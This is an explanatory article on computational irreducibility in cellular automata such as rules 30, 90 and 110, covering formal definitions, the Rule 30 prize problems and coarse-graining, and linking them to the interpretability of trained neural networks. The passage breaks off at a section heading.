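# Computational irreducibility and the interpretability of computations that are not organised like human thought

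## Simple programs, complex behaviour and what interpretability asks

A simple program is one whose complete rule fits in a few lines or a small table. Some simple programs produce patterns so intricate that the only known way to find out what they will do is to run them. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer who has studied these programs since the early 1980s, named this property computational irreducibility. He has also argued that trained neural networks, the systems behind current artificial intelligence, draw on the same sort of computation, and that people should therefore not expect a general account of how the networks work that a human could follow.

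The argument draws on two fields with separate literatures. The older field studies cellular automata and other very small programs. The newer one, mechanistic interpretability, tries to recover a trained network's mechanism from its weights and internal activity. Here, a mechanism means an account of how a system's parts, each with a definite role, interact to produce its behaviour.

### Cellular automata and their rule numbers

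A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states, that all update together at each step. One fixed, deterministic rule sets each cell's next state using only the current states of nearby cells, usually including the cell itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of a row of students in a classroom. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two students beside her is wearing one now. When only one student, in the middle of the row, starts with a hat, the hats over the following classes form an elaborate pattern that would be hard to guess from the rule.

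The automata that matter most here have a single row of cells and two colours, white (written 0) and black (written 1). The rule determines a cell's new colour from the current colours of its left neighbour, the cell itself and its right neighbour. Wolfram called these automata "elementary" because their rules are about as simple as rules can be. Three cells in two colours have 2³ = 8 possible arrangements, and a rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. In *More Cellular Automata*, a section of his 2002 book, Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255. A rule's number is its eight new colours, written in order for the arrangements from 111 down to 000 and read as a number in base 2.

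| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule's eight digits are its whole program. The digits for rule 30 are 00011110, which is binary for 30 (16 + 8 + 4 + 2). The hat rule is rule 90.

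### Rule 30 worked by hand

Rule 30 also has a short formula: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right). OR gives 1 when at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 when exactly one is.

The first row is endless and white except for one black cell. The white cell to its left has the neighbourhood 001, so its new colour is 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1. The black cell has 010, which gives 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1. The white cell on the right has 100, which gives 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1. Every other cell has 000 and stays white, so the next row has three black cells, 111, with white on both sides.

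Five cells can be black in the next row. Their neighbourhoods, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, for which the table gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the row is 11001. For the row after that, the seven neighbourhoods are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which give 1101111. The same procedure produces every later row.

| Step | Rule 250 | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
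| 1 | 101 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10101 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 101010101 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 10101010101 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Under rule 250 a cell turns black if either neighbour was black. Wolfram points out in *How Do Simple Programs Behave?* that the result is a checkerboard, and anyone can write down its millionth row. Rule 90 gives a nested pattern, a triangle that contains smaller copies of itself, and this pattern also has a formula. MathWorld connects it with Pascal's triangle, the table of binomial coefficients. If every second cell in row t is numbered from the left edge, starting at zero, cell k is black exactly when the coefficient "t choose k" is odd. Row 4 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and only the two ends are odd, so row 4 of the pattern is 100000001, where 1 means black.

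Nobody has a comparable formula for rule 30. Wolfram notes diagonal bands on the left side of the picture and white triangles throughout, but far less regularity than one would expect from such a small rule. The column directly below the first black cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Wolfram found no repetition in its first million entries, and his statistical tests showed no meaningful departure from randomness. These findings cover only a finite part of the column and don't establish what happens further down.

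### Four classes of behaviour

A single black cell is a special starting point. In *Four Classes of Behavior*, Wolfram starts the automata from random rows instead and reports that the patterns almost always fall into one of four classes.

- Class 1: almost every start leads to the same uniform state. Rule 254 makes a cell black if any of the three cells was black, so the whole row soon turns black.
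- Class 2: the row settles into simple structures that stay fixed or repeat every few steps. Rule 4 keeps a black cell only where both neighbours are white, and what remains after one step is a scatter of isolated black cells that never changes again.
- Class 3: the pattern seems random in many respects, though small triangles and other structures keep appearing. Rule 30 is the usual example.
- Class 4: localized structures, fairly simple on their own, move about and interact in complicated ways. Rule 110 is the usual example.

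A rule's behaviour depends on its starting row. Rule 90 draws a nested pattern from one black cell but shows class 3 behaviour from a random row. Rule 250 draws a checkerboard from one black cell but shows class 1 behaviour from a random row.

Wolfram first sorted the rules by eye, from thousands of pictures, and only later found that measurable properties mostly agreed with the sorting. Some borderline rules fall into different classes under different definitions. The labels have also changed over time. *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (Wolfram, 1984) placed all the elementary rules in the first three classes and took its examples of class 4 from automata with larger neighbourhoods or more colours. It is usually hard to tell a rule's class from its table, and Wolfram admits that in most cases there is little choice but to run the automaton and look. For example, changing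 one binary digit of rule 110 can produce rule 108, in class 2, or rule 126, in class 3.

### Turing machines and universality

Class 4 attracted attention because of its link with general-purpose computing. The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine*, a head moves along a tape of squares, each marked 0 or 1, and the machine is always in one of several internal states. For each state and symbol under the head, a table of instructions specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

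A universal Turing machine has a fixed table, but it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable program on its tape. Similarly, a cellular automaton is universal if its fixed rule can run any program when the program and its data are encoded in the starting row. Class 4 automata produce structures that keep their shape as they travel and so can carry information from place to place, which led Wolfram to conjecture that these automata are universal. Matthew Cook later proved that rule 110 is universal, so eight binary digits are enough to specify a general-purpose computer.

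Universality concerns what a rule can do over all its possible starting rows. It implies nothing about speed, and a universal rule can still produce uninteresting runs. Under rule 110, for example, an all-white row stays white for ever.

### From von Neumann to Wolfram

The mathematician John von Neumann devised the first cellular automaton while looking for a system that could build exact copies of itself. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam had suggested a grid of discrete cells. Von Neumann's automaton used 29 states per cell and was self-reproducing and universal. In 1970 John Conway introduced the Game of Life, a two-state automaton on a square grid. It is also universal, and it became the most popular cellular automaton.

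Von Neumann had built his automaton for a purpose. Wolfram instead chose simple programs arbitrarily, with no task in mind, and looked at what they did, as he describes in *The Crucial Experiment*. He introduced the rule numbers in a 1983 paper, found the four classes late that year and announced them in January 1984. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, he recalls that he had already published small pictures of rule 30 but only grasped how odd it was on 1 June 1984, when a high-resolution printer let him see many steps at once. His 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* starts from the idea that everyday experience of building things misleads people into thinking that complex behaviour needs complicated rules or plans.

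### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights.

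A training program sets those weights, rather than a person. It starts with random values, runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text, and the desired output is the next word or word fragment. A trained network is thus a program found by search, which here means any program or network reached by mutation, training or enumeration instead of step-by-step design.

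A very small network can compute rule 90. Each unit outputs 1 if its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Unit A computes left + right − 0.5, so it is on when at least one neighbour is black. Unit B computes left + right − 1.5, so it is on only when both are. The output unit computes A − B − 0.5, so it is on when exactly one neighbour is black. A different network can compute the same rule. Its unit A computes left − right − 0.5 and is on when only the left neighbour is black. Its unit B computes right − left − 0.5 and is on when only the right neighbour is black. Its output unit computes A + B − 0.5. The two networks give the same output for every input, so testing from outside cannot show which mechanism is at work.

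### What interpretability asks of a network

Interpretability takes up the question that such testing leaves open. All the weights of a trained network sit in a file, just as all of rule 30 sits in eight digits, and the task is to work out which parts do what. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can barely read. For *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) the aim is a causal explanation, which correlations or a plausible story in words cannot supply. The main methods are these:

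- Probing: researchers train a small classifier to read some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, off the network's internal activity. Success shows that the information is present, though perhaps unused.
- Ablation: they remove or disable a component, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) notes, by setting its activity to zero or to an average value, and see what changes. With unit B disabled, the first network above goes wrong only when both neighbours are black.
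- Activation patching: they run the network on two inputs, copy one component's activity from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly.
- Sparse autoencoders: they train a second network to re-express the activity as a combination of a few items from a long list of candidate features. This helps because a network can pack more features than it has units, so that a single unit responds to several unrelated things.
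- Circuit tracing: they follow the influence of features from the input, through the layers, to the output, and draw the result as a graph.

*Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in the field, lists several of the assumptions behind these methods. Researchers who use patching assume that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, and those who use sparse autoencoders assume that the features found are the network's own and not an arbitrary re-description. Compute is also a constraint, because basic patching requires a separate run for every component tested.

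### Organised like human thought or human engineering

People can read some programs easily because other people wrote them to be read. Here, a system is "organised like human thought or human engineering" if it has three properties. It has separable parts, so someone can describe or replace one without redoing the rest. It reuses parts, as a programmer writes a sorting routine once and calls it wherever something needs sorting. And a person can explain its steps in order, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. Long division has all three properties. Alien computation does its job without the parts, concepts or steps a human would use.

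Interpretability is a matter of degree. In one comparison, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* counted the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) behind GPT-2's response to a single prompt. The ordinary version of this small language model needed 61 heads, and a version with extra training to thin out its connections needed 9. An explanation involving 9 heads is easier to give than one involving 61, but neither number shows that the heads do anything a person would recognise.

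Predicting such a system is different from explaining it. To predict it, somebody must find a later state with substantially less work than running it step by step, while an explanation gives a mechanism that a person can follow. People can explain a lottery machine and still fail to predict the draw, and sailors could use tide tables without knowing why the sea rises. Wolfram's view of which systems can be predicted has changed. In 1984 he conjectured that a simple algorithm might give the value of a cell in class 3, and thought that class 4 alone might require explicit simulation. His later account treats rule 30, a class 3 rule, as the model case of a system with no such shortcut. His argument about neural networks goes from the claim that people can't predict them to the claim that people can't explain them, so it needs a reason why the second claim should follow from the first.

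## What computational irreducibility means and what has been proved

Whether a process has a shortcut depends on how much work it takes to run. When an elementary cellular automaton starts from one black cell, at most 2i + 1 cells can be black in row i, so running it for t steps takes about t² cell updates, or about a trillion for a million steps. Rule 90 has a shortcut that avoids nearly all of these updates.

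### The shortcut for rule 90

Rule 90 reproduces the pattern of odd and even entries in Pascal's triangle because XOR keeps only whether the sum of the two neighbours is odd or even. Suppose a route starts at the first black cell and moves one cell left or right at every step. A cell at step t is black if the number of routes leading to it is odd, and white otherwise.

A route that ends x cells to the right of the centre after t steps has (t + x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2). If t + x is odd, no route reaches the cell and it is white.

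At step 12, the cell at x = 4 has C(12, 8) = 495 routes, an odd number, so it is black. The centre cell, at x = 0, has C(12, 6) = 924 routes, an even number, so it is white.

We can get the same answers from binary digits, without calculating the large numbers. Édouard Lucas proved in the nineteenth century that C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. Here t is 12, which is 1100 in binary. For x = 4, k is 8, or 1000, and its only 1 lines up with a 1 in 1100, so the coefficient is odd. For x = 0, k is 6, or 0110, and its second 1 lines up with a 0 in 1100, so the coefficient is even.

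A number just under a million has 20 binary digits, so about 20 comparisons replace a trillion updates. Making t a thousand times larger adds only ten comparisons.

### Wolfram's definition and its gaps

Anyone can calculate a physical system's behaviour by simulating every step. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, conjectured that in most cases there is no quicker way. In *A New Kind of Science*, he called a system irreducible if predicting its behaviour requires "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself takes. He also wrote that many of the systems in the book are "no doubt" irreducible, but he based this judgement on long experience with pictures of them and did not prove it.

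No system meets the definition if it is read literally, because a programmer can always reduce the number of steps by a fixed factor. In rule 30, for example, four neighbouring cells can be treated as one block. The block's contents four steps later depend only on the block and the blocks on either side, twelve cells in all, so a table with 2¹² = 4,096 entries gives them in one look-up. That look-up replaces sixteen cell updates, and a look-up for a larger block replaces more.

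*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) takes the linear speed-up theorem as one of its starting points. If a Turing machine runs in time f(n), then for any positive ε, however small, another machine does the same job in time εf(n) + n. But this speed-up doesn't change how the work grows. Doubling the number of steps of rule 30 still roughly quadruples the work. A useful definition of computational irreducibility therefore has to compare rates of growth.

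Stored answers cause a similar problem. Wolfram has published the first billion cells of rule 30's centre column, and looking one of them up takes almost no work. A definition can exclude such lookups only if it requires a single finite program that works for every n.

The number of steps also depends on the type of machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n³ steps to run an elementary automaton for n steps, because its head travels back and forth between the old row and the new one. With two tapes it needs about n². Adding more tapes can save only a limited amount of time, since a one-tape machine can simulate any many-tape machine in at most about the square of the time the many-tape machine takes.

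It is also unclear what counts as following the process. Rule 135 is rule 30 with black and white swapped. A program could run rule 135 from the inverted starting row and swap the colours at the end. It would produce row n of rule 30 without computing any earlier row of rule 30, but nobody would call this a shortcut.

### The formal definition of Zwirn and Delahaye

The physicist Hervé Zwirn and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye set out to repair the definition of computational irreducibility. They first compared the time a machine needs to produce all the rows up to row n with the time it needs to produce row n directly. The entries below give growth rates and ignore constant factors.

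| Rule, from one black cell | All rows up to n | Row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | n | constant |
| 2 | n | n |
| 90, 158 | n² | n |
| 30, 110 | n² | unknown |

Writing out a row of about 2n cells already takes time proportional to n, so rules 90 and 158 do as well as any rule with rows of that length. Only rules like 30 and 110 remain as candidates for irreducibility. The definition for them has four steps:

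1. An enumerating machine takes a number n and produces row n, and all the earlier rows appear on its tape in order along the way. It simulates the automaton.
2. An efficient enumerating machine is one that no other enumerating machine beats by more than a constant factor. Its running time is T(n), which for rule 30 grows as n².
3. An approximation of an enumerating machine may write other data in place of the rows. One fixed decoding program must be able to turn each piece of data into the matching row, in much less than T(n)/n, the average time that the simulation spends on a row.
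4. An automaton is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes row n for all n is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

Zwirn and Delahaye proved that if an automaton is irreducible in this sense, no machine can compute row n more than a constant factor faster than an efficient simulation. Suppose a machine M computes the rows. By the definition, M is an approximation, so running the decoder on each piece of data as M writes it gives an enumerating machine. Each of the n decodings takes much less than T(n)/n, so together they add much less than T(n) to the running time. If M were much faster than the efficient simulation, the new machine would be too, which step 2 rules out.

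The proof is short because the definition already contains the difficult claim. To apply the theorem to rule 30, somebody would first have to show that every program for rule 30 follows the simulation closely. The theorem also works in one direction only. The definition requires more than the absence of a shortcut, because a process might have no faster method and still allow a completely different one that is equally slow.

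Zwirn (2013) revised the scheme in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* and extended it to functions on the whole numbers. He noted that a decoder needs about n steps to write row n of such an automaton, so no decoder could finish in much less than T(n)/n. Under the revised limit, the decoder can take time proportional to T*(n)/n, where T*(n) is the running time of the fastest machine of any kind.

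This revision assumes that a fastest machine exists, up to a constant factor. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that this is false for some artificial problems, because any program that solves them can be replaced by a much faster one. Zwirn restricts his theory to functions that have a fastest machine and hopes that these include most cases of interest.

Zwirn also distinguished two strengths of irreducibility. A function is strongly irreducible if every program has to follow the enumeration for every n, and irreducible if every program has to do so for infinitely many n. Suppose f is strongly irreducible, and define g so that g(2i − 1) = f(i) and g(2i) = 1. Half the values of g are trivial, so g is not strongly irreducible, but the others are as hard to compute as those of f, so g can still be irreducible. Zwirn also proved that irreducibility carries over between two functions if each can be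 quickly converted into the other. So if rule 30 is strongly irreducible, its negative, rule 135, is too.

Neither paper proves that any particular function is irreducible. The 2011 candidates included 2ⁿ written in base 10, n!, the nth prime number, rule 30 and rule 110. Zwirn's later remarks weaken the case for 2ⁿ and n!. A machine can reach a high power by repeated squaring, which skips most of the lower powers, and it can multiply the factors of n! in any order. The definition also concerns complete rows, and some automata that appear irreducible have large-scale features that people can predict by coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single summary cells.

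### What complexity theory offers

The time hierarchy theorem, a result in complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory computations need), shows that some computations have no large shortcut. It implies that two-tape Turing machines can solve some yes-or-no problems in time n² log² n that no such machine can solve in time n².

The proof constructs such a problem. Each input is the text of a program p, and the task is to run p on its own text for a limited number of steps and give the opposite of its answer. A program that solved this problem within the limit would have to give the opposite of its own answer when run on its own text, which is impossible. A machine that runs p step by step can solve the problem, but it takes slightly longer than the limit because simulation adds overhead.

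Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor of about log² n across all the programs it might run. Their result relies on no unproved assumption, but it concerns all programs taken together, and many individual programs have shortcuts. It does not settle whether a particular run, such as rule 30 from one black cell, has one.

Cook's proof that rule 110 is universal encoded programs so inefficiently that a short computation could take exponentially many steps. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found an encoding that slows a program down only polynomially, meaning that the slowdown grows as a fixed power of the program's running time. This let them classify the problem of predicting rule 110, which is to find the colour of a given cell after t steps from a given starting row.

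P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting t steps of rule 110 is in P because simulating them takes only about t² updates when the starting row has no more than about t cells. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of parallel processors can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Neary and Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which means that every problem in P can be converted into it quickly in parallel. Therefore, if predicting rule 110 were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

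Most complexity theorists believe that P is larger than NC, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no NC algorithm can predict rule 110 from arbitrary starting rows. Rule 90 does have such an algorithm, because each later cell is the XOR of certain starting cells, which processors working in parallel can combine quickly. Neary and Woods's proof that predicting rule 110 is P-complete doesn't exclude smaller savings, such as a method that takes t^1.5 steps on an ordinary computer.

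No one has proved that rule 30 is P-complete, or even universal. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, observes that people proved other systems universal by assembling separate, recognizable structures, and that rule 30 has no obvious structures like these. He still expects it to be universal. Even from a proof of either property, we would learn little about the pattern that rule 30 produces from one black cell.

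### The Rule 30 prizes

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the centre column of rule 30, the cells directly below a single black starting cell:

- Problem 1: does the column always remain non-periodic?
- Problem 2: do black and white cells occur equally often on average, in the limit?
- Problem 3: does computing the nth cell take at least order n computational effort?

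Problem 3 is the one about irreducibility. Direct simulation takes about n² updates, and Wolfram knew of no method whose work grows as a lower power of n, though he expected that one might exist. He tried without success to train a neural network to compute the column with less computation.

His wording of Problem 3 differs from his formal statement. A method that took 5n steps would be consistent with the wording, which is that the work is "at least O(n)". Under the formal statement, no method can keep its work within a fixed multiple of n, so a 5n-step method would refute it. A positive answer to either version would not prove irreducibility in the strict sense, because it would not rule out a method that takes n^1.5 steps. For the millionth cell, such a method would need about a billion operations, while simulation needs a trillion.

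The other two questions, Problems 1 and 2, are even weaker tests of irreducibility, because a shortcut could exist even if both answers were positive. In the Thue–Morse sequence, for example, entry n is 1 if the binary form of n contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The sequence never becomes periodic, and 0 and 1 occur equally often, yet anyone can find an entry from the digits of n. A positive answer to Problem 3 would also give a positive answer to Problem 1, because if the column did become periodic, people could find the nth cell from n's position in the cycle.

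The numerical evidence agrees with Wolfram's expectations.

| Cells of the centre column | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 5,032 | 4,968 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,768 | 499,232 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,025,038 | 499,974,962 |

A fair coin tossed a billion times would stray at least this far from an even split about one time in nine. The column also showed no period in its first billion cells. But such evidence can mislead. Wolfram describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million more.

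On Problem 1, Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Her proof runs rule 30 sideways. Given a cell, its right neighbour and the cell below it, the rule fixes the left neighbour: left = below XOR (centre OR right). Two adjacent columns therefore determine every column to their left. If both repeated with period p from some step onwards, all of those columns would too. A column far enough to the left stays white for a whole period after that step, so it would have to stay white for ever. But the edge of the pattern eventually reaches it and turns it black, which is a contradiction. The argument needs two columns, and nobody has extended it to one.

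*Rule 30* (Das, 2022) claimed an analytic solution to Problem 1, but *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) still described the problem as open in September 2026. Condrey's paper rules out the simplest case, a column that eventually keeps one colour. If the centre stays white for ever, the right half of the starting row determines the left half. Unless the whole row is white, that left half has a black cell in every second place without end, which is impossible in a row with finitely many black cells. A centre that stays black needs a similar endless pattern. Condrey acknowledges that Jen's earlier results had already excluded the black case. The problem remains open for every period of two or more.

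Condrey's proof uses the OR in rule 30. Under rule 90, which has only XOR, if the starting row has one black cell on each side of the centre, the centre stays white forever. Condrey used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to draft text, write scripts and find references, and says he derived and checked the proofs independently.

Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, shows how much regularity rule 30 can have without yielding a shortcut for the centre. Each diagonal parallel to an edge of the pattern becomes periodic. On the right-hand side, each diagonal even has a formula like the one for rule 90. In the eighth diagonal, counting from the right-hand edge, the cell at step n is black exactly when this sum is odd:

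C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16)

At step 8 the sum is 3060 + 1 + 0, so the cell is black. But the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, so finding its cell at step n this way requires the formula for diagonal n + 1. Nersissian gives no bound showing that constructing that formula takes less computation than simulation. He proves that the periods of the diagonals grow without limit, and says that his results on them do not determine the long-run behaviour of the centre column.

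Problem 2 is easy to answer for a random starting row. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if a fair coin sets every starting cell, each later cell is black with probability one half. The lemma behind the proof is too strong as printed. It says that the XOR of a fair coin with any bit is fair, but the XOR of a coin with itself is always 0. The conclusion still holds because Rule 30 turns one fair random row into another, so the left neighbour is independent of the cells it combines with. The argument does not apply to the single black cell in Problem 2, because that is one particular starting row rather than a random one.

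Neither people nor AI systems appear to have solved any of the three problems as of September 2026. Computational irreducibility remains a conjecture for rule 30. Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds for explicit computations are weak, reflecting only the time needed to read the input. For the nth cell of the column, that is about log n steps.

### Undecidability and chaos

A question is undecidable if no program answers every instance of it correctly. The standard example is Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which also underlies some of the limits on interpreting programs. The colour of a given cell of rule 30 at step n is always decidable, because a program can find it with about n² cell updates. Irreducibility concerns how much computation such an answer requires.

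Questions about an unlimited future, such as whether some pattern ever appears, can be undecidable. Wolfram treats this as a consequence of irreducibility, because if nobody can skip ahead in a process, there is no general way to find out what it does after infinitely many steps. But a rule can still be easy to predict from some starting states even when some questions about it are undecidable, as rule 110 is from an all-white row.

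Chaos, in the technical sense, involves sensitivity to the starting state. Small errors in measuring the start grow until the forecast is useless, as in weather prediction. Rule 90 is sensitive in this way. If one starting cell changes colour, the difference spreads outwards by one cell per step on each side. Yet if the starting row is known exactly, a cell at step 1,024 can be computed directly as the XOR of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right. When Rule 30 starts from one black cell, the start is also known exactly, but no shortcut is known.

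### Randomness, incompressibility and depth

The centre column of rule 30 looks random, and for many years Wolfram's software used finite rule 30 systems to generate random numbers. A stricter notion of randomness comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string is incompressible, and so random in this sense, if that program is about as long as the string. Nearly all strings are incompressible, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can be shortened by more than ten binary digits.

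The column of rule 30 is far from random by this standard. Its first billion cells can be specified by a short program for the rule, plus the number 1,000,000,000, which takes 30 binary digits. Statistical tests don't detect this because they check the output for particular regularities and don't search for the program that produced it.

| Sequence | Short description | Known shortcut to entry n |
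|---|---|---|
| Thue–Morse | yes | yes |
| Rule 30, centre column | yes | no |
| Coin tosses | almost never | no rule to shorten |

Rule 30 is hard to predict even though eight binary digits and a starting cell contain all the information needed. The difficulty is in computing the result from them, whereas a coin toss is hard to predict because we lack information about it.

Charles Bennett designed logical depth to measure that computation. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time a universal machine needs to produce it from its shortest program. A string of n zeros is shallow because its program does little more than write it out. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program consists mostly of the string itself and an instruction to print it. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run. The first n cells of rule 30's centre column would be moderately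 deep, with a depth of about n², if no short program produces them much faster than simulation does. This is also unproved. No general procedure can compute logical depth.

Zwirn and Delahaye rejected depth as a definition of irreducibility. A single cell is either 0 or 1, and a short, fast program can print either digit. Each cell of the column is therefore shallow, however much work it takes to find out which of the two programs is right for a given n.

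## Predicting an irreducible system without running it in full

Computational irreducibility limits how quickly a system's exact later states can be predicted. Even if somebody proved rule 30 irreducible, easier questions about its later rows might still have quick answers. For example, the published cells of the centre column suggest that about half of the next million will be black, though nobody has proved this.

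Physicists routinely predict the pressure of the air in a room without tracking individual molecules. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) looked for similar summaries of cellular automata, but required them to be exact.

### Coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a projection, a table that turns each possible block into one summary cell. The summary cells must follow a rule of their own. Running the original automaton for N steps and then projecting has to give the same row as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If f gives the middle block after N steps of the original rule, g is the coarse rule and P is the projection, the condition is:

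P(f(x, y, z)) = g(P(x), P(y), P(z)) for all neighbouring blocks x, y and z

Three blocks are enough because a cell affects only its immediate neighbours at each step, so nothing more than N cells away can reach the middle block in N steps. A computer can test the condition by trying all 2^(3N) arrangements of the three blocks. The projection fails if two arrangements with the same summary cells lead to different summary cells for the middle block after N steps. If it passes, the match lasts for ever, because the same test covers every later coarse step.

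One of their published pairs reduces rule 146, in class 3, to rule 128, in class 1. Rule 146 makes a cell black if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001. Rule 128 makes it black only for 111. The blocks have three cells, and the projection keeps only whether a block is completely black:

| Block | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

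Three starting arrangements show the match:

| Three blocks | Middle block after three steps of rule 146 | Summary cells at the start | Result of rule 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 111 111 | 111 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 111 101 111 | 000 | 1 0 1 | 0 |
| 000 001 000 | 010 | 0 0 0 | 0 |

It works for all 512 arrangements because under rule 146 a run of three black cells can come only from a run of five. Suppose the leftmost of the three had the neighbourhood 100. The next cell's neighbourhood would then begin with 00, and only 001 would make that cell black. The third cell's neighbourhood would begin with 01, which always gives white. If the leftmost cell had the neighbourhood 001 instead, the second cell would be white for the same reason. All three neighbourhoods must therefore be 111. In the same way, five black cells can come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

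The equivalent projection does not work for blocks of two cells. After two steps of rule 146, the blocks 10 00 01 give 11 in the middle, while 00 00 00 give 00. The projection reduces both arrangements to 0 0 0, so the coarse rule would have to give two different outputs for the same input.

Rule 128 has an easy shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side of it were black at the start. So a block of rule 146 is completely black after three million steps only if 6,000,003 particular starting cells were all black. Checking those cells replaces about nine trillion updates.

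The coarse picture that allows this saving stays the same when a block switches from one partly black arrangement to another, even though the switch can alter the later rows of rule 146 without limit. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a coarse-graining of rule 146 that discards much less. It uses blocks of six cells and merges only those whose differences die out, which leaves 62 colours in place of the 64 possible blocks, and it is as complicated as the original. In their scheme, a coarse rule can be simpler in kind than the original only if it discards details that matter to the original's later behaviour.

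### The 256 elementary rules and rule 110

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. They failed with the other sixteen, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They also mapped which elementary rules reduce to which others, using blocks of up to four cells, and found that the coarse rule was never visibly more complex than the original.

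In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that more computing power would let them coarse-grain the sixteen. They sampled 10,000 automata for each of several block sizes and numbers of colours, and checked whether some block could never appear after the first few steps. As the blocks grew, the share of automata with an impossible block approached 100 per cent. An automaton with an impossible block can always be coarse-grained, because the projection can turn that block black and every other block white, and the summary row then stays white.

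This evidence doesn't help with rule 30, which has no impossible blocks. Its formula is left XOR (centre OR right), so changing the left neighbour always changes the new cell. To produce any desired block, you can choose the two rightmost cells of the previous row freely, then fill in the others one at a time, moving left. The other fifteen rules have the same property on one side or the other. Any coarse-grainings of these sixteen rules must be of a more interesting kind that doesn't rely on impossible blocks.

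Rule 110 has an impossible block, 01010. Under rule 110, the pattern 010 can arise only from the neighbourhoods 111, 110 and 100, in that order. The white cell in the middle of 01010 ends one 010 and begins another, so its neighbourhood would have to be both 100 and 111. Projecting 01010 to black and every other five-cell block to white therefore reduces rule 110 to rule 0, which turns every cell white.

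Israeli and Goldenfeld also found less drastic summaries of rule 110. With six-cell blocks they could merge only one pair of the 64 possible blocks, but with twelve-cell blocks they could eliminate 1,131 of 4,096 colours. These summaries lose only differences that die out. They describe rule 110 as the only elementary rule known to be irreducible, on the grounds that it is universal. But universality doesn't establish irreducibility under the formal definition, so it is more accurate to say their result shows that a universal rule can have a predictable summary.

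Their search was slow because the number of projections grows rapidly with block size, reaching about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for seven-cell blocks. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, built up each projection one block at a time and abandoned it as soon as it broke the condition. On an ordinary laptop, they covered all pairs of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new reductions, all with blocks of five or six cells.

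### Whether the summary answers a useful question

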